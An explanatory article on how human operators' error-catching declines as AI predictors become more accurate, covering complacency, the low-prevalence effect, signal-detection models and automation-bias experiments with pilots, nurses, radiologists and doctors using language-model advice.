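# Human error when AI predictions become accurate and reliable

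## How human and machine errors combine

An AI predictor is a computer system that estimates what will happen or what state something is in, and gives the result to a person as a forecast, risk score, diagnosis or alarm. The operator, who may work in a control room, cockpit or clinic, receives the prediction and is responsible for the decision. Operators usually make the final decision because the predictor will sometimes be wrong and somebody has to notice. Better predictions remove some errors but introduce others, because people check a machine that is nearly always right less than one that often fails, and they lose practice at doing the work without it.

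*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes VIPER, a program that Idaho National Laboratory developed with the American utility PSEG for the circulating water systems at two nuclear plant sites. VIPER shows a diagnosis of a pump's condition, the model's confidence in it, and a forecast of the pump's measurements. It also links to the operations log, because a sudden change in the readings may mean only that someone switched a pump off on purpose.

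Suppose an AI system tells a control-room operator that a cooling-water pump will probably fail within two days. The operator can believe the forecast and take the pump out of service, or judge it wrong after looking at the vibration and temperature readings and leave the pump running. An operator who dismisses a correct forecast may lose the pump, while one who acts on a false forecast shuts the pump down needlessly and may neglect another that needed attention.

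### What counts as a human error

In its usual technical sense, a human error is an action or decision that fails to achieve what the person intended or what the task required. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) reviews sixty years of attempts to make this definition more exact. Most people in the field still use terms from the psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason. In a slip, the intention is right but the execution is wrong, as when an operator means to stop pump A but presses the button for pump B. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to restart the pump after a repair. In a mistake, the operator acts as intended, but the plan is wrong because the operator misjudged the state of the pump. Most errors in using predictions are mistakes in this sense.

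People using an automated aid can also make omission and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, a pump is overheating, but no alarm sounds and the operator does not check it. A commission error is following a wrong machine output despite available evidence against it. For example, an operator shuts down pump A because the screen identifies it as faulty, even though the gauges point to pump B.

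Many researchers object to the term "human error" because it often names a fault of design or organisation. In a classic case from 1942, pilots of the B-17 bomber kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that the two controls had identical switches, side by side, so he fixed a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones extended this work in 1947, and according to Read and colleagues these "pilot errors" then virtually disappeared. Among later critics, David Woods asked in 1983 how design induces errors, and Erik Hollnagel doubted that human error exists as a distinct phenomenon. Read and colleagues favour a systems view, in which an accident can happen even when everyone involved performs normally.

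The objection applies to every number below. The rate at which an operator catches wrong forecasts also depends on their screen, workload and training, and a low rate may result from a display that puts the vibration readings three menus deep. When we count a wrong decision as the operator's, we are identifying where in the chain it arose, without deciding who should have prevented it.

### Two fields that study these errors

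Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of engineering methods for identifying the errors people could make in a task and estimating the probability of each. The analyst breaks the task into steps, identifies what could go wrong at each, and assigns each failure a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that a person fails at that step. According to Skogstad et al., the methods generally build this figure from standard values, for example one for each type of task. The analyst then adjusts it for performance shaping factors, conditions such as stress, training or interface quality that make failure more or less likely. In a nuclear plant, the result goes into the same risk model as the failure probabilities of valves and pumps. Read and colleagues report long-standing doubts about the accuracy of the estimates, and some specialists would keep identifying possible errors but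 stop estimating probabilities. It is unsettled whether the methods carry over to AI. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writing from the Halden research project on nuclear control rooms, thinks they can, provided the method starts from the human's role and not from the technology.

In human-computer interaction experiments, a participant typically makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again, so the experimenter can see whether the decision changes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. A participant who is right at first and gets wrong advice can keep their answer or switch to the AI's (over-reliance). A participant who is wrong at first and gets correct advice can switch to the AI's answer or keep their own (under-reliance). If the participant and the AI agree from the start, the experimenter can't tell whether the participant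 relied on the advice.

### Accuracy, reliability and calibration

Predictor accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct in some set of cases, and it holds for other cases only so far as they resemble that set. Reliability is a broader claim. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines it as dependable performance of the intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, supported by evidence. An accuracy figure alone does not specify the period or the conditions.

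Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission built two models to monitor the recirculation pumps of a simulated boiling water reactor (*Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, 2025). One learned normal operation from four hours of steady full-power data and flagged readings that departed from it. The other learned to identify six malfunctions, all pump runaways or seal failures, from simulated runs of sixty seconds each. Both did well on the malfunctions they were meant for, but worse on a leaking heat exchanger tube, because the seven measurements they received did not capture that fault well enough. An operator who had seen the models succeed on seal failures would have had no reason to expect them to do worse on the leak.

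Accuracy also doesn't measure how failures are distributed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a system that fails predictably on certain tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. An operator can learn to watch for predictable failures. The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks, so the result applies to forecasting tools only by analogy.

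Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 80% of those made with 80% confidence should come true. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping predictions by stated confidence, taking the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that proved correct, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on the larger groups. A useful forecast also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to cases where the predicted event will happen. If 2% of a plant's pumps fail each month, a predictor that gives every pump a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which pump to inspect. Pan and colleagues want calibration and discrimination measured wherever a confidence threshold determines whether to act.

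The term "calibrated" also applies to an operator's trust when it matches the machine's reliability. Bye distinguishes trust from trustworthiness because a user can trust a system that gives wrong answers, or distrust one that is always right.

### Counting the errors of the team

In a simple model, three quantities determine how often the operator and predictor together reach a wrong decision. The first is the predictor's accuracy, *r*. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong predictions that the operator notices and corrects. The wrong-override rate, *o*, is the share of correct predictions that the operator replaces with a wrong decision.

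A wrong decision can arise along two paths. The predictor errs, with probability 1 − *r*, and the operator misses it, with probability 1 − *d*. Or the predictor is right, with probability *r*, and the operator overrules it wrongly, with probability *o*. The paths exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

team error = (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) + *r* × *o*

The table applies the formula to 10,000 predictions. The inputs are illustrative rather than experimental, and are based on the assumption that the operator catches a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

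| *r* | *d* | *o* | Wrong predictions | Uncaught | Correct predictions overridden | Wrong decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 500 | 250 | 190 | 440 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 100 | 70 | 99 | 169 |

As the machine's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the team's total errors fall by more than half, from 380 to 169, but the share of machine errors that go uncaught rises from 20% to 70%.

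At 95% accuracy, even the number of uncaught errors is higher than at 90%. The predictor makes half as many errors, but the operator misses two and a half times the share, so 250 get through instead of 200. Uncaught errors increase whenever the missed share grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. (The total in the 95% row depends on the override rate. At *o* = 0.01 it would be 345, a little below the total in the first row.) An operator cannot miss more errors than the predictor makes, so above 98% accuracy, fewer than 200 errors get through even if the operator catches none. On these numbers, greater accuracy can mean more uncaught errors between 90% and 98%.

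An operator who accepted every prediction would make 1,000 wrong decisions at 90% accuracy and 100 at 99%. The operator's judgement reduces the first total to 380 but raises the second to 169, because at 99% the operator corrects 30 errors and wrongly overrides 99 correct predictions. Judgement reduces the total only when *d*(1 − *r*) is greater than *r* × *o*. With *r* at 0.99 and *d* at 0.30, the override rate would have to stay below about 0.3%. A person who accepted everything would make fewer wrong decisions than the operator in the last row, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) holds that following an accurate system in everything is mere compliance, not appropriate reliance, however good the results.

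This calculation is not enough reason to remove the operator. The 99% figure applies to the conditions in which the predictor was tested, and the leaking tube in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study was outside such conditions. The formula also counts all errors equally. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, and 70 uncaught errors could easily do more or less harm than 99 needless overrides.

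Some settings need far more than 99% accuracy. Bye notes that AI engineers may speak of correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of roughly one in a million. The two figures don't quite measure the same thing. But to bring a 94% predictor down to one wrong decision in a million by checking alone, an operator would have to miss only one wrong answer in 60,000 and never override a right one, which no human can do.

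*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar account, using an example in which an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. The team is right every time if people reject only wrong recommendations, but just 33.3% of the time if they reject only correct ones. How often people follow the AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they use it, and an evaluation has to report *d* and *o* separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same recommendation based on its experiments. In one task, people who read explanations written by a language model agreed readily with correct predictions but recovered least often from incorrect ones, although the differences between forms of support were not statistically significant.

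Measured values of *d* and *o* need careful interpretation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as how often users switch to the AI's advice when it is wrong, which is close to 1 − *d*, and under-reliance as how often they do not switch when it is right, which is close to *o*. Both measures include only cases in which the user at first disagreed with the AI. They therefore omit cases in which an operator independently reaches the same wrong answer as the predictor, which in a plant would be uncaught errors. The AI assistants in the study were also right only 71% and 64% of the time over sequences of 30 problems, so each participant saw roughly nine to eleven errors. An operator with a 99% accurate predictor sees about one error per hundred predictions and may behave quite differently.

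The formula takes *r*, *d* and *o* as given. In practice they move together, through several kinds of human error:

- checking less as errors become rare, which lowers *d*;
- accepting a wrong prediction against the evidence, or failing to look for what the predictor left out;
- misreading what a forecast or a probability means, which can lower *d* or raise *o*;
- overriding predictions that are right, which raises *o*;
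- misjudging *r* itself, because action on a forecast changes the outcome and hides whether the forecast was correct;
- losing the skill to correct the machine or to take over from it.

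## Why people stop noticing errors as errors become rare

The detection rate *d* can fall for two reasons. The operator may look at the evidence less often, accepting the forecast for the cooling-water pump without opening the vibration readings. Or the operator may look but want stronger evidence before deciding that the forecast is wrong, and so dismiss as noise an odd reading that would once have prompted a call to the maintenance crew. Aviation psychologists have mostly studied the first cause, using simulated cockpits, while vision scientists have studied the second by having people search for rare objects in pictures.

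### Looking less often

Complacency means checking a machine less often than its error rate and the cost of a miss warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one.

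Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. They missed failures only when they also had to fly an aircraft, so the failures themselves were not hard to see. Control-room operators nearly always have other tasks besides monitoring.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested automation with reliability closer to that of real equipment. Participants performed a manual flight task while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays, and the researchers also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure across three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. Performance was worse on the more demanding displays and fell further as participants gained experience with the system. In a dissertation on the same questions,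 *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) found that people who reported more trust in automation and used it more often monitored worse, though this correlation doesn't establish that trust was the cause. A single failure per person is realistic but yields little data. Each participant either catches it or doesn't, so *d* can only be estimated for the group.

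*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2012) compared four levels of alarm reliability and recorded where people looked. Sixty-five engineering students steered, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges in a flight simulation. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each of three ten-minute blocks. Four groups had an alarm that signalled most but not all of the malfunctions, and a fifth group had no alarm. The last column of the table is the alarm's failure rate multiplied by the share of its failures that participants missed, assuming they dealt with every malfunction the alarm signalled.

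| Malfunctions the alarm signalled | Silent failures per participant | Silent failures participants caught | Malfunctions that escaped both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 15 | 75% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 12 | 71% | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 6 | 58% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 3 | 51% | 3.0% |

Detection fell steadily as the alarm improved, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The 13 people with the best alarm faced only 39 silent failures and caught 20, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Even if the measured rates are right, the share of failures missed only doubled while the alarm's failures shrank to a fifth, so fewer malfunctions went uncaught overall. In the previous section's illustrative table, by contrast, better accuracy increased the number of uncaught errors at 95%. A meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which Onnasch and colleagues cite, also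 found that people and automation together do better as reliability rises, although below about 70% they did worse than people working alone.

The eye-tracking results are firmer. Students with the two most reliable alarms spent a low and steady share of their time looking at the gauges. Those with the least reliable alarm looked more and more as the session went on, much like the group with no alarm. The first two groups underestimated their alarms' reliability, putting the 87.5% alarm at 80% and the 93.75% alarm at 87%, so overrating the alarms does not explain why they looked less.

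### Wanting more evidence

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which participants looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, an artificial version of baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a target, they missed 7% of the targets. When 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If we treat a wrong prediction as the target, *d*, the share of errors caught, fell from 93% to 70%. But unlike a baggage screener, a person checking a prediction has already seen the machine's answer.

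Detection gets much worse as items become rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered it by roughly the same number of percentage points. This matters for AI predictors because a 1% error rate may be made up of many kinds of error, each far rarer than 1%. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, similarly notes that perhaps one in a hundred mammograms shows a cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer.

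Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and in drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. The effect also occurs when viewers control how long they look. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance used brief signals, whereas a screening image stays up until the viewer moves on. In North American breast screening, which finds three or four cancers per thousand women, the radiologist can look for longer but has little reason to expect that it will help.

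Some misses are hasty responses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who answer "absent" hundreds of times in a row can develop a habit of pressing that key, and in one experiment people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Others happen because people stop searching too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss lie in areas where their eyes never settled, and it attributes most low-prevalence misses in the laboratory to the same failure. So the two causes of a falling *d* overlap, because someone who expects to find nothing also searches less of the picture.

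Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people report fewer real targets and also fewer false ones. Either a stricter standard of evidence or skipped checks would produce this pattern. An operator who accepts a prediction without examining it won't catch it if it is wrong or mistakenly overrule it if it is right. Researchers can't distinguish the two causes by counting errors, so they have to record where people look.

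Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen a category as its members become rarer, so they start reporting things they would previously have let pass. Cox examines whether feedback explains why rarity has one effect or the other, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same question with a meta-analysis. The answer matters for AI predictors because some operators learn within minutes that a forecast was wrong and others never do.

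### The signal-detection model

Signal-detection theory describes how a person or machine should decide whether a faint signal is present. Suppose the operator compares each prediction with the other evidence and forms an impression, *x*, of how wrong it looks. *x* is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for correct predictions and *d′* (read "d-prime") for wrong ones. The sensitivity *d′*, which is different from the detection rate *d*, measures how well the evidence separates wrong predictions from correct ones. A better vibration sensor or a more skilled operator raises *d′*.

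The operator rejects a prediction when *x* is above some criterion, *c*. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*, then:

share of wrong predictions rejected: *d* = Φ(*d′* − *c*)

share of correct predictions rejected: Φ(−*c*)

The share of correct predictions that an operator rejects equals the wrong-override rate *o* if every such rejection leads to a wrong decision. Raising the criterion for rejecting a prediction lowers this share, but it also lowers the share of wrong predictions the operator catches. The operator therefore can't cut needless overrides without missing more errors unless *d′*, the ability to tell wrong predictions from correct ones, improves.

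The best criterion depends on how common errors are. Let *p* be the share of predictions that are wrong, which is 1 − *r*. Before the operator looks at any evidence, the odds that a prediction is correct are (1 − *p*)/*p*, or 99 to 1 when *p* is 0.01. Suppose that a missed error and a needless rejection cost the same, and that the two kinds of correct decision are equally valuable. An ideal observer then rejects a prediction only when the impression is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a wrong prediction as from a correct one. For the two normal curves, this likelihood ratio at *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting it equal to (1 − *p*)/*p* and solving for *x* gives the ideal criterion:

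*c* = *d′*/2 + ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

The table works this out for *d′* = 2.

| *p* | Required ratio | *c* | Wrong predictions caught | Correct predictions rejected | Wrong decisions per 10,000 | If the operator accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 15.9% | 1,587 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 701 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% | 405 | 500 |
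| 0.01 | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 95 | 100 |

The observer in the last row has the same eyesight, evidence and diligence as the one in the first, but catches only 10% of errors instead of 84%. A vibration reading might be 20 times as likely if the forecast is wrong as if it is right. If the forecast had even odds of being right before the reading, it would now very likely be wrong. But if forecasts are 99% accurate, this one is still about five times as likely to be right as wrong, so the observer accepts it. The observer's judgement then adds very little, because catching ten errors and overruling five correct predictions only reduces wrong decisions from 100 to 95.

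Treating the two mistakes as equally harmful is a poor assumption for a nuclear plant. If they differ, the required ratio becomes (1 − *p*)/*p* multiplied by the harm of a needless rejection and divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the ratio at *p* = 0.01 drops from 99 to 9.9, and the ideal observer catches 44 of the 100 errors but rejects 158 of the 9,900 correct predictions. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the ratio returns to 1, and the observer again catches 84 errors but rejects 1,571 correct predictions, about 19 for every error caught.

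That may be tolerable if the operator only sends someone to take a second vibration measurement, but ruinous if every rejection shuts down a pump. Better evidence also helps. When *p* = 0.01 and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct prediction, increasing *d′* from 2 to 3 raises the ideal detection rate from 10% to 49%.

People seem to adjust less than the model recommends. A rough calculation from Wolfe and colleagues' figures puts their participants' *d′* at about 2.95, assuming they raised false alarms as often as they missed targets when half the pictures contained one. An ideal observer with that sensitivity who weighed misses and false alarms equally would miss 53% of targets at 1% prevalence, but the participants missed 30%. They may have thought a miss was worse than a false alarm, or only partly taken in how rare the targets were. *Transparent systems, opaque results*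 reports a similar pattern in research on diagnostic automation. People depend more on more reliable aids, but the increase is smaller than the gain in reliability warrants, so they fall further and further short of the best attainable performance.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even one who divided attention in the best possible way would miss some failures. Onnasch and colleagues cite Moray and Inagaki's view that researchers should judge operators first by their monitoring strategy, and not only by the faults they detect.

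In the Onnasch experiment, a gauge malfunction lasted ten seconds before the gauge reset itself, so participants had to look at least 60 times in a ten-minute block to be sure of catching every one. Those 60 looks would turn up five malfunctions that the least reliable alarm had missed, but only one that the most reliable alarm had missed. Every look also took time from steering and fuel management, which carried equal weight in the experiment. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would catch about half of the malfunctions. The students with the most reliable alarm caught 51%, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether they were careless or dividing their effort sensibly.

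Checking a single prediction is worthwhile when *p* × *h* × *L* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance that the prediction is wrong, *h* is the chance that a check reveals an error if there is one, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *k* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *L*. In an invented example, a check takes two minutes and reveals 80% of errors, and a missed error takes three hours to repair. At 90% accuracy, a check saves 14.4 minutes on average, so it is clearly worth the two minutes. At 99% it saves 1.44 minutes, and the operator does better to skip it. But if a missed error takes 30 hours to repair, checking is as worthwhile at 99% as it was at 90% with the smaller loss. Checking less as a predictor improves may therefore be sensible in one plant and dangerous in another where missed errors do more damage.

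An experiment would need more than a low detection rate to show true complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists the elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. The standard is hard to set. Researchers would need to calculate it from the error rate, the consequences of a miss and the competing tasks, preferably before collecting any data, and then measure directly how often people look. They could also make misses more serious without changing the error rate. Someone who was checking sensibly would then look more often, while a complacent person would not.

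The standard also has to reflect what the operator could have known. After 100 correct predictions in a row, a true error rate of 3% is still just about plausible, since a predictor with that rate would produce such a run roughly one time in twenty. An operator who stops checking after a short run of successes is assuming more reliability than they have evidence for. This criticism applies less to an operator with years of experience.

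By this standard, the experimental evidence is mixed. The eye-tracking results support Moray and Inagaki, since people looked at the gauges less when the alarm needed less backup. The 1993 experiment is harder for them to explain. Some participants in its constant-reliability group used an automated routine that missed many malfunctions, which a sensible operator would have watched closely. Onnasch and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that operators were insensitive to the level of reliability. They suggest that people may make an all-or-nothing choice about whether to rely on the automation, rather than adjusting their checking by degrees. In their data, the change came somewhere between 69% and 75% reliability. If so, improving a predictor from 95% to 99% might hardly change how often operators look, because they would already have largely stopped looking.

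There is much less evidence about AI predictors that are wrong only once in a hundred cases. The experiments that show the effects of rarity most clearly use gauges, baggage and medical images, and the recent work by Cox and by Caruso and colleagues also concerns visual search. Experiments on AI advice often use far less accurate assistants, like those in *Adjust for Trust*. One obstacle is the number of predictions required. An experimenter has to show each participant about 1,000 predictions from a 99% accurate system to observe their responses to ten wrong ones. With fewer predictions, most of the measured differences between participants are noise.

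### Habituation in slow safety review

Operators of pumps and aircraft may have seconds or minutes to notice an error, while a nuclear regulator's staff may spend months on one technical review, and a licensing case can take years. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) considers what happens when AI writes summaries for these reviewers, flags unusual data, and checks whether a submission meets the requirements.

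A slow review process gives reviewers time to think. It also has several layers, so an error missed at one may be caught at another, and staff must justify their conclusions in writing. Stein worries that checking fades anyway, too gradually for anyone to notice. The submissions are long, dense and hard to grasp as a whole, so a reviewer has a strong incentive to accept a tool's finding that nothing is missing. If the tool is right 95% of the time, its worst failures may come only after months of good results, when people have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort. Testing the tool when it is introduced would not reveal this problem, because reviewers who check carefully in the first month may not do so after two years.

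Extra reviewers may help less than expected. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag, and suggests that each reviewer may assume somebody else has checked the output. Four reviewers who each independently catch 30% of errors would together catch 76%. But if all four skip the same check because the tool has always been right, they may catch little more than one reviewer would.

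Direct evidence for this is scarce, as Stein acknowledges, because regulators have not yet used AI on a large scale in nuclear reviews. For habituation over months or years, Stein relies on general reviews of automation bias and complacency rather than observations of people reading safety documents. The participants in the 1993 experiment spent two hours with their automation. Checking can decline within an hour or two, so a decline over two years is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how far it would go or whether written justifications and second reviews would stop it.

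Stein proposes watching for the decline by recording how often reviewers accept, change or dispute the tool's findings, and how deeply they verify them. The acceptance rate alone is ambiguous, because reviewers will change fewer findings whether they have stopped reading closely or the tool has improved. To distinguish the two, an organisation has to know which findings were wrong. Reviewers may hear nothing for years about a mistaken finding they approved, so the organisation has to plant errors or have someone repeat a sample of reviews without the tool.

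## Accepting a wrong prediction and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It produces commission errors when the machine gives a wrong answer and omission errors when it gives no warning. Reduced monitoring can also produce both kinds of error. For example, an operator who never opens the vibration readings can't notice that they contradict the forecast. But operators also accept wrong forecasts after opening the readings, because the forecast has already affected what they look for and how they interpret what they find.

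### From a wrong output to a wrong decision

Suppose the predictor reports that a bearing in the cooling-water pump is wearing out, when the real problem is a half-closed valve upstream. The operator reads the forecast first, and so asks whether the bearing is failing instead of why the pump is vibrating. The high vibration fits a worn bearing and a half-closed valve equally well, but the operator isn't comparing the two. Stein calls this hypothesis narrowing, in which people may search less widely for other explanations once an automated system has framed the likely problem. The operator then sees that the bearing's temperature is normal. Without the forecast, the operator would have taken this as evidence against a worn bearing, but now suspects a faulty temperature sensor.

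Some of this deference is sensible when the predictor is usually right. Operators go wrong when they count the forecast twice, first as evidence and again by letting it change how they interpret the other evidence. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the odds in favour of its forecast start at 9 to 1. Suppose a normal temperature reading is 20 times as likely if the forecast is wrong as if it is right, even allowing for faulty sensors. The odds drop to 0.45 to 1, a 31% chance that the forecast is right, and the operator should reject it if the two possible mistakes are equally serious. An operator who partly discounts the reading because of the forecast, and treats it as only four times as likely, arrives at 2.25 to 1, or 69%. That operator accepts the forecast and makes a commission error despite having looked at all the relevant readings.

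Omission errors can arise from similar reasoning about a monitor's silence. Suppose 2% of pumps have a certain fault and the monitor detects it 95% of the time. If the monitor stays silent, the chance of that fault falls to about 0.1%, so an operator has good reason to be reassured. But if the monitor can't detect the fault at all, the chance is still 2%. The models in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's simulations were nearly unable to detect the leaking heat exchanger tube. Stein notes that people treat an automated system's silence as informative even when it may only reflect gaps in the training data or the limits of what the system can detect.

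### The first experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the state of the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the other indicators on the display were always right. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task than people with it. Those with it missed events it failed to announce and followed its recommendations even when these contradicted both their training and the other indicators.

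Mosier and colleagues had already tested airline pilots in a similar way in a cockpit simulator (*Automation Bias*, 1998). During the flight, the automation gave a false warning of an engine fire. Every pilot who received it shut the engine down, although the same pilots had said in interviews that they would only reduce the engine to idle if they had nothing but such a warning to go on.

When the pilots said they would choose idle, they already knew that ignoring a real fire is far more dangerous than shutting down a healthy engine, so that difference in risk doesn't explain why they shut the engine down in the simulator. Pilots who described their decisions afterwards tended to remember signs of trouble that had never appeared, which is a stronger clue to the cause. The warning may have led them to see the instruments as confirming a fire, or they may have filled in the missing evidence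 later, when asked to justify what they had done.

### Nurses and doctors with misleading advice

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations. The screen also showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

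Participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are changes in performance based on the concern ratings, not the share of patients whom participants misjudged. They are also results for the two extremes of prediction quality, not the average effect of using the tool.

The misleading predictions did the most damage in cases that nurses handled easily on their own. The algorithm performed poorly on some of these cases, and the nurses rated emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse instead of correcting it. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when they highlighted data that didn't support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overrode everything else.

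Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients. They don't attribute the losses to laziness or to a conscious choice to let the AI decide, and their follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. A change in thinking fits the double counting described above, although we can't tell from ratings alone which data a participant considered. Another limitation is that most participants were undergraduates and no real patient was at risk.

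Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found smaller effects among practising clinicians. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states diagnosed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. The possible diagnoses were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

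The standard AI model's predictions raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their baseline, or by 4.4 points with explanations. Predictions from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points. Accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline when the biased model's predictions came with explanations, which might have helped clinicians see that it was relying on the wrong features. Stein reports that the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, and Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) likewise concludes that explanations did not reduce the harm.

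In some experiments, people answer both before and after seeing the advice, which shows how often they abandon a correct answer. A lower average score doesn't show this. In the studies of clinical decision aids that Stein reviews, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Because these clinicians had already done their own search and reached the right conclusion, a failure to look can't explain their errors.

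A wrong prediction may do almost as much harm when people see it after making their own judgement as when they see it first. A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan gave six radiologists 200 mammography examinations with AI recommendations. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one step on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own judgement. When they saw it afterwards, they revised a correct first reading towards the wrong advice in 33.9%. If wrong advice did most of its harm by framing the problem, radiologists who had already formed a view should have done much better. In this small study they did only slightly better, which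 suggests that a wrong recommendation can also change the weight people give to evidence they have already examined.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for its diagnosis in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of such advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

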